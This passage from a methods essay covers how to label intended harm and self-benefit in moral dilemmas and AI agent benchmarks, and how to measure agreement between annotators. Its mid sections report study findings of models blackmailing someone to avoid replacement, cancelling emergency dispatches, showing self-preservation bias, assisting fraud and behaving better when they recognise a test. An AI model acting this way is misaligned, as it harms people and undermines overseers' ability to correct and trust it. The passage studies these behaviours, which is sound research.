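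LLaVA's coefficient for self-benefit changes from −0.17 in text to +0.46 in pictures, but the practical effect depends on how often the model acts anyway. In the dilemmas about numbers, LLaVA acted about 10% of the time in text and almost always in pictures. If its rate in text was 10% without self-benefit, the coefficient would lower it to about 9%. If its rate in pictures was 95%, the coefficient would raise it to about 97%. The rates may have been less extreme in the dilemmas used to measure self-benefit, which would make the effects larger, but they can't be worked out from the coefficients alone.

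Unlike Switch and Footbridge, those dilemmas also have equal numbers on the two sides, because Yang and colleagues wanted to isolate one attribute at a time. Where lives are at stake, the agent therefore usually sacrifices as many as she saves. In one lifeboat story, she can throw two people into the water to save a sheep and a fox. Most readers would refuse whether or not the deaths were a means of saving the animals. The benchmark includes no human answers to its dilemmas, so nobody knows how much people's answers would change with the same labels.

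The 71,895 samples in this part of the benchmark come from only 23 dilemmas. As with Christensen's 46 stories, precise results for these dilemmas may not hold for new ones, and the size of the benchmark makes this easier to overlook.

### Newer tests that combine several features

Two other recent studies bear on intention less directly, because their stories vary it along with other features. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, rate dilemmas alone and then discuss them in pairs or threes with copies of themselves. After discussion, the models rated sacrifices in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone to save five, as more acceptable. The coefficient was 0.59, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the seven-point scale were about 1.8 times as high. Ratings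 for "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

Pushing someone and flipping a switch differ in both directness and intention, so the models may have become more tolerant of direct harm, of using people, or of both. The result still shows that the answers a model gives alone may not predict those it gives in a group, which matters for any label whose effect researchers have measured only in single models.

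The most recent of these tests examines whether models can follow a ranking of moral rules. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, from Gemma 3n E4B to Gemma 4 26B. The models answered first without instructions and then with one of four rankings. The "Utility" ranking tells the model to minimise harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. The "Dual-Process" ranking puts avoiding direct personal harm to humans above minimising total harm. The other two rankings are versions of these with an added rule about protecting the agent.

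Without instructions, the choices of nine of the ten models most closely matched the Dual-Process ranking. When instructed to follow the Utility ranking, all ten still turned the trolley in Switch in over 90% of runs. But nine refused to push a large person off a footbridge in more than half of the runs, although the instructions required it. The models also strongly tended not to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for his organs. In each of these dilemmas, one death would save five people.

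Singh and colleagues describe these four cases as increasingly direct and personal. But pushing the large person and taking the patient's organs also use the victim as a means, while turning the trolley does not. The lifeboat case separates directness from intention slightly better, because it is doubtful whether the plan uses the passenger, as with the patient in Rescue 911. The models still refused, so directness may matter apart from intention, although the lifeboat case differs from Switch in other ways too. The trapdoor version of Footbridge that Bago and colleagues used would separate the two better still.

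CORDA treats a refusal to answer as a choice to do nothing, on the grounds that inaction has foreseeable consequences. This makes little difference for nine of the models, which refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 19%, so some of its apparent decisions not to harm anyone may have been refusals to discuss the subject.

CORDA's scores reveal even less about self-benefit. A model's score for a ranking is a weighted average of how well it follows each rule:

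M = Σ w(i) M(i) / Σ w(i)

M(i) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model follows rule i. The lowest rule has a weight of 1. Each higher rule's weight is the sum of all the weights below it plus 1, divided by a constant β. If β is 1, the weights double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so each higher rule outweighs all the lower ones together.

In the longest ranking, protecting the agent is sixth of seven rules. If all seven apply and β is 1, its weight is 2 out of a total of 127, so a model that ignored its own survival would lose less than 2% of its score. Singh and colleagues do not report a separate result for that rule, so a model could score highly on this ranking with almost any attitude to self-preservation.

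## Labels for everyday stories and for the conduct of AI agents

A writer of sacrificial dilemmas can make it clear whether a death is a means or a side effect. Everyday stories and records of an AI agent's actions are not written for this purpose, so anyone who wants to apply the same labels to them has to infer the labels. Some of this material already has a field called "intention" or "benefit", but the field may not record the same thing as the label.

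### A stated goal is not an intended harm

For *Moral Stories* (2020), Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues had online workers write 12,000 stories about everyday conduct. Each has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. The intention is a reasonable goal of the main character, and both actions must fulfil it.

In one story, James works in an open-plan office and wants to eat lunch at his desk while he finishes a project. He buys a salad in the moral version and a curry in the immoral version, where the smell annoys his co-workers and disrupts their work. Their annoyance isn't a means by the counterfactual test, because James would have as much reason to buy the curry if it had no smell. Whether it is a side effect or an accident depends on whether he thought about the smell, which isn't in the story.

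In another story, a police interrogator called John wants information from a suspect and orders waterboarding until the suspect talks. The suffering is a means, because without it the suspect would have no new reason to talk. But the intention sentence gives a harmless goal, as it does for James. A program that searched intention sentences for harmful goals would wrongly conclude that John didn't intend the harm. The consequence sentence mentions only that the suspect cracks and that John can't tell whether the information is reliable, so an annotator has to infer the suffering from the norm, which forbids causing pain, and from what she knows about waterboarding.

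Because the story writers had to give their characters reasonable goals, few characters in the collection probably harm others out of hatred. The collection is also a poor test of whether a model recognises intended harm. Emelin and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to tell moral actions from immoral ones. When the test stories involved unfamiliar norms, it was right 84% of the time from the action alone, 92% with the norm added, and 93% with the situation and intention as well. The two actions in a story share one intention, so the intention alone can't show which action is immoral. Adding the consequence raised accuracy to 99%, which the researchers attribute to the story writers' habit of giving moral actions good consequences.

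### Whose benefit?

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, adapted 100 stories from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday dilemmas, to test models for fairness. Each story has a "described person", whose gender and race the researchers could vary. Three annotators judged whether each of two options was good, neutral or bad for this person. They then recorded which option favoured the person, regardless of which was right, and the majority answer was used. The annotators agreed far more about which option favoured the person than about what ought to be done.

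The label suits its purpose of detecting whether a model treats the described person worse under some conditions. Across 13 models, decisions turned against the person 4.4 percentage points more often when the model had to work out the person's identity from a logic puzzle than when the text stated it.

Using the same label for self-benefit would be a mistake, because the described person is not always the one deciding. In the published example, a teacher must decide whether to report a colleague and close friend who is bullying students. The described person is the bully, and silence favours the bully, so the label is "stay silent". The teacher stays silent to save the friendship, but a parent later reports the bullying and the teacher is dismissed for negligence.

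The annotation guidelines call the options actions that the described person may take, which doesn't fit this example. An annotator interested in self-benefit would first have to record who is deciding, or she could badly misread the results. Without any information about identity, the models chose the option that favoured the described person in 28% to 48% of the dilemmas. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the described person plays a bad role and the right action is not the one that benefits them, so these rates don't necessarily show unselfishness.

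### Harm and gain in text games

MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that records the choices programs make in 134 text games, which together have more than 572,000 scenes (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, 2025). Labels on each action cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including killing, physical harm and "intending harm". A separate measure, disutility, counts the scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off. The agent's gains include game points, achievements, money and social influence.

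Intention therefore has its own label, separate from the damage. But the label describes the action in the story, and the program that selects the action may have no such intention. A program that picks actions at random still receives "intending harm" labels, and the benchmark uses that program as its baseline, with a score of 100 for every kind of violation.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to earn game rewards and tested them on ten games.

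| | Random choice | Trained for reward | Trained, then steered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Game points | 12.0 | 29.7 | 15.6 |
| Money | 100 | 151 | 91 |
| Intending harm | 100 | 172 | 75 |
| Killing | 100 | 162 | 101 |
| Disutility to others | 100 | 177 | 102 |

The steered agents gave equal weight to the trained agent's preferences and to a program's predictions of the ethical labels. This removed much of the harm and most of the extra points.

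Training for reward made every kind of violation more common, by 30% to 97%, and intended harm was near the middle of that range, so this is weak evidence that reward favours intended harm in particular. The scores are also totals for a whole game, so an agent that keeps its character alive longer may collect more of every label. The money a character gains is also different from the points that training rewarded, since a game could award points for giving money away.

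### A side effect with a price

In newer tests, a language model decides whether to cause harm while doing a job. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) puts nine models in charge of two tractors harvesting corn. An autopilot drives until an obstacle blocks the route. The model can then drive on, swerve, which usually uses 2 units of fuel, or take a much longer route. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units and damages the tractor, but there is no penalty for running over an animal. The briefing doesn't mention animals, but each prompt names the animal ahead.

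The main measure is how often a model drives over the animal. In one briefing, the crew's score depends on crops, teamwork and "morality", which the researchers leave undefined. The other briefing omits morality.

| Model | Morality in the briefing | No mention of morality |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
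| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The animal's death is not a means, since the tractor would reach the corn just as well if the animal weren't there. Brazilek and colleagues say that no death was an accident, because every model avoided almost all the rocks. Avoiding the rocks shows that the models understood the stated costs, but not that they foresaw each death. When GPT-5.6 Terra drove over a boar, for example, it described the boar as "safe to pass". Still, the option was worded "drive over it", so "side effect" is a reasonable label for most of the deaths.

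Fuel represents the agent's gain, but saving it achieved little. No tractor ran out, and Terra brought in the most corn from its own field while killing almost no animals. The models had no advance information that fuel would be plentiful, and some hit animals more often when swerving used more fuel. Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit and 39% when it used 8. But swerving required no fuel about a fifth of the time, and some models hit animals even then.

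The morality briefing also makes morality part of the score, so the model may gain credit by sparing an animal. When the researchers said explicitly that the treatment of animals counted, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.0% to 0.6%. A low rate may therefore reflect concern for animals or an attempt to score well, and Brazilek and colleagues do not determine which. The rates also depend heavily on wording. Removing four instructions about driving, none of which mentioned animals, reduced Gemini's rate from 39% to about 4%.

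The game also includes a harm that is closer to a means. The models could take corn from a neighbour's field, and on average they took between 1.9 and 4.3 of the neighbour's five crops per shift. Their plan uses the neighbour's corn, although a strict annotator could say that the neighbour's loss itself adds nothing to the harvest. The morality briefing made no significant difference to these thefts. That doesn't show that models are less likely to avoid harm as a means, because the game paused for a decision about each animal but listed the neighbour's corn among the ordinary destinations.

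### Harm to protect an assigned goal

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies conflicts in which a model must either do something harmful or lose a goal. It combines 14 goals with 18 harmful actions to make 252 conflicts. In one, the model can avoid permanent replacement only by threatening to reveal someone's affair. All the results come from one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

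In the simplest version, the model chooses between two lettered answers. The researchers took the score that the model gives each letter before it answers, and subtracted the score for refusing from the score for doing harm. The difference, d, is the log odds of the harmful answer, so 0 means a probability of 50% and 2 means about 88%. They also had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, and then fitted the equation

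d ≈ a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

Goals and harms together accounted for about 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. The model was more inclined to do harm for a goal it rated as important, and less inclined when it rated the harm as severe.

The researchers then put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios.

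| How the model meets the conflict | Harmful action |
|---|---:|
| Chooses between two lettered answers | 37.5% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Acts by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Works in a mailbox, told that only the harmful action will save the goal | 45.3% |
| Has the relevant emails open but must work that out | 25.4% |
| Must also find the emails | 2.8% |

The last figure overstates the model's restraint, because in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused. The harmful-action rate is the share of runs that reach a decision multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. Here that is about 0.16 × 0.175, or 0.028, so the model chose harm in a little over one in six of the runs where it decided.

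In every conflict the harmful action is a means of keeping the goal, but the harm itself can be either a means or a side effect. Blackmail works through the victim's fear, so the fear is a means. Another of the actions is cancelling an emergency dispatch and knowingly leaving someone to die. The death is a side effect if the goal requires only that the dispatch be cancelled.

Three of the goals concern the model's own operation: avoiding ten minutes offline, removal for a year and permanent replacement. Others concern an employer's projects or other people's welfare, including the lives of a hundred people. These goals could be used to compare harm done for the model with harm done for others, but the rates in the table are averages over many conflicts. Even the goal of avoiding replacement comes from the prompt, so a model that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced may only be doing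 what it was told.

### What could benefit a model?

A model might be said to benefit from harm because it earns a reward, completes an assigned goal or keeps running. One of these can happen without the others. For example, an agent told to copy some files and then shut itself down completes its goal by ceasing to run. A reward during training changes how the model will behave, but a score mentioned in a prompt need not change the model. In HarvestBench, a fresh copy with no memory of earlier choices makes each decision, so the copy that saves fuel never gets to use it.

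For an AI agent, continued operation is the closest parallel to a passenger's survival in a lifeboat. The case for calling an agent's efforts to keep running self-interested begins with instrumental convergence, the argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running because it can't pursue the goal once someone switches it off. This argument doesn't require the agent to have feelings.

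*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this bias. A model considers the same performance figures in two roles, once as a system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. If it exaggerates the drawbacks of switching in the first role and dismisses them in the second, its advice depends on its role. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links harmful conduct under threat of shutdown to a self-preservation trait, and reports that adjusting a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with the trait can influence that conduct. "Self-interest" is a useful name for such a trait if it predicts conduct across many situations.

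The reason to describe only the behaviour is that other explanations fit the same results. A model that argues for whichever side it is given, as a lawyer does, would also change its advice between the two roles. Researchers could check this by asking the model to argue for its own replacement, or to advise on two systems when it is neither. *Justice After Identity* (2026) distinguishes between writing as though one wants to survive, preserving oneself to complete a task, and experiencing one's existence as valuable. Only the last requires experience, which none of these tests can detect.

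Models may not misbehave only because they are play-acting for the tester. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes simulations in which a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. But this may just mean that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, whatever its reasons for misbehaving otherwise. Misconduct also doesn't have to serve the model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of models assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers, which have no obvious connection with keeping the model running.

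The behavioural test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed could narrow down a model's reasons for doing harm. Researchers could guarantee that the model will keep running whatever it does, and see whether it still does the harm. If it no longer does, continued operation was probably among its reasons, though perhaps only as a means of finishing its task. Without deciding whether the model has interests of its own, an annotator can record whether the act increased a score, completed an assigned goal or kept the system running, and whether the prompt told the model to pursue that result.

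## Writing and applying the labelling rules

Annotators who know all the definitions can still label the same story differently, because the definitions don't cover what to do when a story leaves something out. A codebook, the written rules for assigning labels, has to settle such cases in advance. It works best if annotators answer questions about one fact at a time and the label follows from their answers, because a researcher can then see exactly which questions two annotators answered differently.

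### A codebook in nine questions

The annotator first notes who acts, what the agent is trying to achieve, who suffers the harm and what the harm is. If there are several harms, she answers the questions separately for each. She may answer "cannot tell" to any question.

1. When the agent acted, did she expect the harm? Answer "yes" if she thought it certain or likely, and "risk" if she thought it only possible.
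2. Did she want the harm for its own sake?
3. Would her plan, as she understood it, still have worked if the victim had come to no harm?
4. Would it still have worked if her act had not affected the victim at all?
5. Does the story state each of these answers, or did you infer it? Copy out the words you relied on.
6. What is the alternative to the act? Use the one that the story's question names or, if it names none, doing nothing.
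7. Compared with that alternative, does the agent gain, and what does she gain?
8. Does anyone else gain?
9. Does the story give the agent's gain as her reason for acting?

The harm is intended if the answer to question 2 is yes, or if the answer to question 3 or 4 is no. When the agent has several goals, a no to question 3 or 4 for any one goal is enough. A driver who swerves both to save five people and to inherit the victim's house therefore intends the victim's death. If the harm isn't intended, question 1 separates side effects from accidents, and harms that the agent saw only as a risk have their own label.

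When an annotator answers "cannot tell" to one question, the answers to the others can still narrow the label. For the story about James and his curry, the annotator can record "side effect or accident", which gives more information than leaving the label blank and is more honest than guessing between the two.

Gain and motive have separate fields because either can occur without the other. These fields and question 8 also distinguish the different meanings researchers have given to "benefit".

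### Four worked scenarios

*Tea.* Tom has won the last place on a research trip, and Priya wants to go instead. The night before, she puts a drug in his tea, knowing it will make him sick for a day. He is too ill to travel, and she takes his place.

*Sluice.* A flood will reach a village by evening. Hanna, an engineer who lives elsewhere, opens a sluice that sends the water down a disused canal. She knows that a farmer has left his tractor there and that the water will wreck it. The village stays dry and the farmer loses his tractor.

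*Dog.* A guard dog has broken loose and is running at five children. Owen opens a gate so that the dog turns into a lane. He knows that the lane leads back to the children and that the dog will attack a man walking along it. The dog mauls the man, which gives the children time to get indoors.

*Gas.* Lena and four colleagues are stuck in a cellar filling with poisonous gas. She turns on a fan that blows the gas into the next cellar, where she knows a man is lying unconscious. The five survive and he dies.

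| Question | Tea | Sluice | Dog | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Wanted it for its own sake? | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Plan works if the victim is unharmed? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Plan works if the victim is unaffected? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intention label | Means | Side effect | Means | Side effect |
| 7. Agent gains? | Yes, the trip | No | No | Yes, her life |
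| 8. Others gain? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Gain given as the reason? | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Cannot tell |

Annotators should have little trouble with Tea, because Priya's plan depends on the sickness itself. In Sluice, they are most likely to disagree about whether Hanna benefits. One may say that she gains nothing, and another that an engineer who saves a village will earn praise or keep her job. A rule to count only gains mentioned in the story would settle this, and the label for benefit would be "no".

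Dog has the same structure as Loop, and reasonable people will disagree about it. An annotator who stops at question 3 will say the man's wounds are a side effect, because the children would have been just as safe if the dog had only stopped to bark at him. Another will object that Owen is using the man as a decoy. Under question 4, the second annotator is right, because the dog would have reached the children if it had run straight past the man.

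A drawback of that rule is that it also counts Sam's death in the library story as a means, since Jack needed his lie to reach Sam. Given the closeness problem, no wording of the question is likely to get every such case right. But the codebook records questions 3 and 4 separately, so a researcher who prefers the strict view can find every story with a yes to question 3 and a no to question 4 and relabel it.

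Annotators will disagree about whether the act in Gas is selfish or a rescue. Lena benefits whatever her intention was, so the answer to question 7 is yes. Most readers will assume that she wanted to live, but the story doesn't give that as her reason for acting, so the answer to question 9 is "cannot tell".

The benefit label can depend on which alternative the action is compared with. Suppose that the cellar has a small window through which Lena, but none of the others, could climb out. Turning on the fan saves her life compared with doing nothing, but gains her nothing compared with climbing out. If the story ends with a choice between turning on the fan and climbing out, then under question 6 the annotator compares the fan with the window and records no gain.

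### Disapproval and the word "intentionally"

None of the nine questions asks whether the agent harmed anyone intentionally, because people's use of "intentionally" depends partly on whether they disapprove. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Some participants read a version with "help" in place of "harm".

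Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people, concerned a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of it, 30% said he had moved them out intentionally.

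Under the codebook, the environmental outcome is a side effect in both versions, because the chairman expects it but doesn't want it for its own sake, and would have made his money without it. Most people who read the harmful version would apparently have labelled the outcome intentional if a form had asked them only whether he acted intentionally.

On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave the agents an average of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggested that people may call a side effect intentional because they are ready to blame the agent for it, but the same correlation would appear if they blamed the agent because they thought the effect was intentional.

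Researchers have replicated the result many times, and *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, by Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, lists replications with other stories, languages and populations. One used 16 different cases and still found the asymmetry, although the order of the cases affected the answers. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* reports that people were also more willing to say that the harmful chairman knew about the outcome, intended it, decided to bring it about and was in favour of it. The same asymmetry could therefore affect answers to Question 1 of the codebook, which is one reason to make annotators copy out the words that support their answers.

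Researchers still dispute the explanation. Knobe's results seem to show that moral considerations affect what people count as intentional. On a rival account, people don't really think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but say so because a "no" would sound like an excuse. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood asked participants how far they agreed that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment, but did so knowingly and should be blamed. This let participants deny the intention without excusing him. They agreed about as much as others agreed that the helpful chairman didn't help intentionally.

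Sytsma and colleagues replied that some people may have accepted the whole statement only because it was their one chance to blame him. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that covered every combination of intention and responsibility. About 52% gave first place to the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and 21% to the statement that he was to blame but had not harmed it intentionally. In a second study, with 250 people, ratings were similar whether people saw one statement or all four.

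These two studies suggest that people don't say "intentionally" only to express blame, and that adding a box for blame to a codebook would therefore not solve the problem. However, the samples were modest and came from people who had answered an advertisement for a free personality test.

Emotion is another possible cause of the asymmetry. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues that emotion leads people to call bad side effects intentional, while thoughts about what is statistically normal lead them to deny that good ones are. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* argues that morality influences these judgements, but not through emotion. Until this disagreement is resolved, researchers shouldn't assume that describing the harm in blander words will remove the bias.

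### What annotators see, and when

The order in which people learn the facts can also change their judgements, as reported in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) reused the 64 stories that include Steve and the shelf, and asked 37 students how many punishment tokens, from 0 to 6, each agent deserved. The students sometimes learned what the agent believed before they learned what happened, and sometimes afterwards.

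| | Belief, then outcome | Outcome, then belief |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempt (expects harm, none occurs) | 3.02 | 3.31 |
| Accident (expects no harm, harm occurs) | 1.50 | 1.32 |

In both rows, students gave more weight to what they had read last. The difference for accidents narrowly missed statistical significance, and both differences are small compared with the effect of intention. Agents who expected harm received 3.80 tokens on average, against 0.89 for those who didn't.

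A second experiment, with 62 students, varied the order of the questions. Each student rated how wrong the act was in one block of stories and how much punishment it deserved in another. For accidents, the average punishment rating was 2.36 out of 6 among students who rated punishment first and 1.59 among those who rated wrongness first. The order made no clear difference to ratings of wrongness. The researchers suggest that thinking about wrongness directs attention to the agent's intention, and that this carries over to ratings of punishment.

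The students were giving verdicts, so neither experiment shows that order changes labels. But an earlier question affected answers to a later one even when the two were about different stories, and Knobe's results link blame to how people describe intention. It is therefore safer to collect the labels before asking for any moral verdict, or to have different people give the labels and the verdicts. Where a story's layout allows it, the annotator can read as far as the act, answer the first five questions, and only then read the outcome.

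Shafiei and colleagues' published guidelines list the columns in a different order. Annotators chose between the two options from the dilemma alone, rated each option's consequences for the described person, and chose again after reading what would follow. The last column records which option benefits that person. Anyone who filled in the columns in order had therefore decided twice what was right before labelling the benefit. The three annotators still agreed almost perfectly about benefit, so the order may not have biased those labels much. But annotators who share a bias can still agree, and intention labels are probably easier to distort than benefit labels.

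Annotators should also not see anyone else's verdict. A researcher who labels *Moral Stories*, for example, should remove the tags that mark one action as moral and the other as immoral. If the labels will be used to test a language model, annotators should not see the model's answers either.

Precautions cannot stop an annotator from disapproving while she reads, so researchers need to measure how much her disapproval affects the labels. They can do this by including pairs of stories that differ in one feature, such as Knobe's chairman stories, where the side effect is harmful in one version and helpful in the other. Suppose annotators say the plan needed the side effect in 30% of harmful versions and 10% of helpful ones. The plans are identical, so the 20-point gap must come from the moral difference or from chance. Each annotator should see only one version of a pair, because otherwise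 she may notice the purpose and make her answers match.

The same method can check whether benefit affects the intention label. If Lena stands safely outside the cellar and operates the fan from there, the answers to questions 7 and 9 change, but the answers to questions 1 to 4 should stay the same. But comparing pairs can't reveal a mistake that an annotator makes in both versions, so annotators also need practice stories with agreed answers.

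### Experts, crowd workers and language models

Experts are the most likely to understand the difference between a means and a side effect, and to notice when a story is like Loop. But they also have their own commitments, such as a strict view of closeness. Anyone who recognises a famous dilemma may also recall its published label instead of reading the story.

Even a dataset with expert annotators may take its labels from elsewhere. Nie and colleagues write in an appendix that the labels for their moral stories came from the papers that first published the dilemmas. Their two annotators marked the passages that supported each label. This is a useful check, much like question 5, but it can leave a confusing label from an original paper in place.

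Their accounts also give some idea of cost. Experts took about 20 hours to mark the passages at $25 an hour, or roughly $2.40 for each of the 206 stories in the moral and causal collections. Crowd workers, paid $12 an hour, gave 5,150 yes-or-no answers for $2,500, or about 49 cents each. Five crowd answers therefore cost about as much as the expert work on one story. This comparison understates the cost of crowd labelling, because those workers only gave verdicts, and a form with nine questions would take them longer.

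Crowd workers can show how ordinary readers understand a story, but without training they will probably use "intentional" as Knobe's participants did. Other features, such as whether the harm was avoidable, may also influence their labels, as they did for readers in the experiment by Fränken and colleagues. Specific questions and a few corrected practice stories should help with both problems.

Language models are cheap enough to label thousands of stories, but early results on intention were poor. Nie and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on passages that a person had already selected. It correctly identified who benefits in 77.5% of cases, compared with 54.2% for a program that always chose the more common label. For means and side effects, it was right in 57.9% of cases, slightly below the 62.5% such a program would score. Current models are far more capable and may do much better, but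 a researcher should check this on stories with known labels.

Models can also share the human bias. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked several open models to rate from 0 to 10 whether the agent in each of 80 stories like Knobe's had caused the side effect intentionally. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. The human ratings come from an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories.

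| Rater | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Gap | Gap before fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 | 0.39 |

The models' apparent lack of bias before fine-tuning doesn't make them good annotators. The codebook counts no side effect as intended, so the correct rating for all these outcomes is 0. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave bad side effects 5.59 and good ones 5.35, which could mean that it did not distinguish the stories. Raimondi and colleagues also reduced the gap between these ratings almost to zero in the three smaller fine-tuned models by replacing the activity in one layer with that of the version before fine-tuning. But a rater who always answers 5 has no gap either, so a smaller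 gap is an improvement only if the ratings also become more accurate.

These are fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and the question they answered contained the word "intentionally". A newer model that answers the codebook's questions one at a time might show less bias, and the paired stories can test that.

Running a model twice does not provide a second annotator. When Nie and colleagues sampled ten answers from chat models to each of a few stories, all ten answers to each story were the same, so any mistake would have been repeated. Readers should also be able to tell who did the labelling. Shafiei and colleagues write that people labelled the benefit in their dilemmas, but in one table caption they call the column of benefit labels an "LLM-vote".

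For a collection of moderate size, it makes sense for an expert to write the codebook and practice stories, and for two trained annotators to label every story independently. The expert then settles their disagreements and adds a rule for each new kind of dispute. A model can take over part of the labelling once it has matched the trained annotators on stories it has not seen and given the same intention label to both stories in each chairman pair.

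## Measuring agreement between annotators

Before an expert settles the disagreements between two annotators, a researcher should measure how often they independently gave the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of stories on which their labels match. This share includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who tossed coins to choose between "means" and "side effect" would agree on about half the stories.

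### Allowing for chance

Several statistics correct for luck with the same formula:

(Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement, and Pe is the proportion expected by chance. The result is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate Pe.

Cohen's kappa suits two annotators who both sort every story into unordered categories. Its chance agreement, Pe, is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but at their own observed rates. If one annotator labels 30% of stories "means", the other labels 40% "means", and both label the rest "side effect", they would agree by chance on "means" for 12% of stories and on "side effect" for 42%, so Pe is 0.54.

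Fleiss' kappa works for three or more annotators if every story has the same number of labels, even if different people label different stories. Po becomes the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over the stories, and Pe is calculated from all the labels pooled together.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement we would expect if someone shuffled all the labels among the stories. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, which suits ratings on a scale, where 6 against 7 matters less than 1 against 7. A researcher who uses the codebook's partial labels could treat "side effect or accident" as closer to "side effect" than to "means".

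Gwet's AC1 is meant for collections of stories where one label is much more common than the rest. It assumes that annotators guess only when a story is hard, and that few stories are hard when nearly all the labels are the same. With two labels, the chance agreement Pe is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of stories given a particular label, averaged across annotators.

### The same 92% in two collections

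Suppose two annotators label 100 scenarios and agree on 92 of them.

| | Second annotator: side effect | Second annotator: means |
|---|---:|---:|
| First annotator: side effect | 90 | 4 |
| First annotator: means | 4 | 2 |

Each annotator labels 94 items "side effect" and 6 "means", and the two agree on 92 of the 100. For Cohen's kappa, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. For AC1, Pe is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, and the same formula gives 0.91. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.29.

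In a second collection, the annotators agree on "side effect" for 46 scenarios and on "means" for another 46, and again disagree on 4 each way. Each annotator uses each label 50 times, so Pe is 0.5 by either method, and kappa and AC1 are both 0.84.

The annotators disagree 8 times in each collection, but kappa compares this with the number of disagreements expected if they had labelled at random, using each label as often as they did. In the balanced collection the expected number is 50, so 8 is very few. In the lopsided one, where both annotators nearly always say "side effect", it is only about 11, so 8 is not much lower.

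Defenders of AC1 object that the annotators were plainly not labelling at random, and that kappa unfairly lowers their score because there were few "means" stories. This objection is fair, but AC1 has a worse problem here. Annotators who did label at random, at the same rates of 94% and 6%, would be expected to get an AC1 of about 0.87. The actual score of 0.91 is therefore poor evidence that the annotators can recognise harm as a means.

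When one annotator labels a harm a "side effect", the other agrees 96% of the time, but when one labels it a "means", the other agrees only a third of the time. Comparing the two kinds of harm requires both labels to be reliable, so this collection isn't ready for use, however high its AC1.

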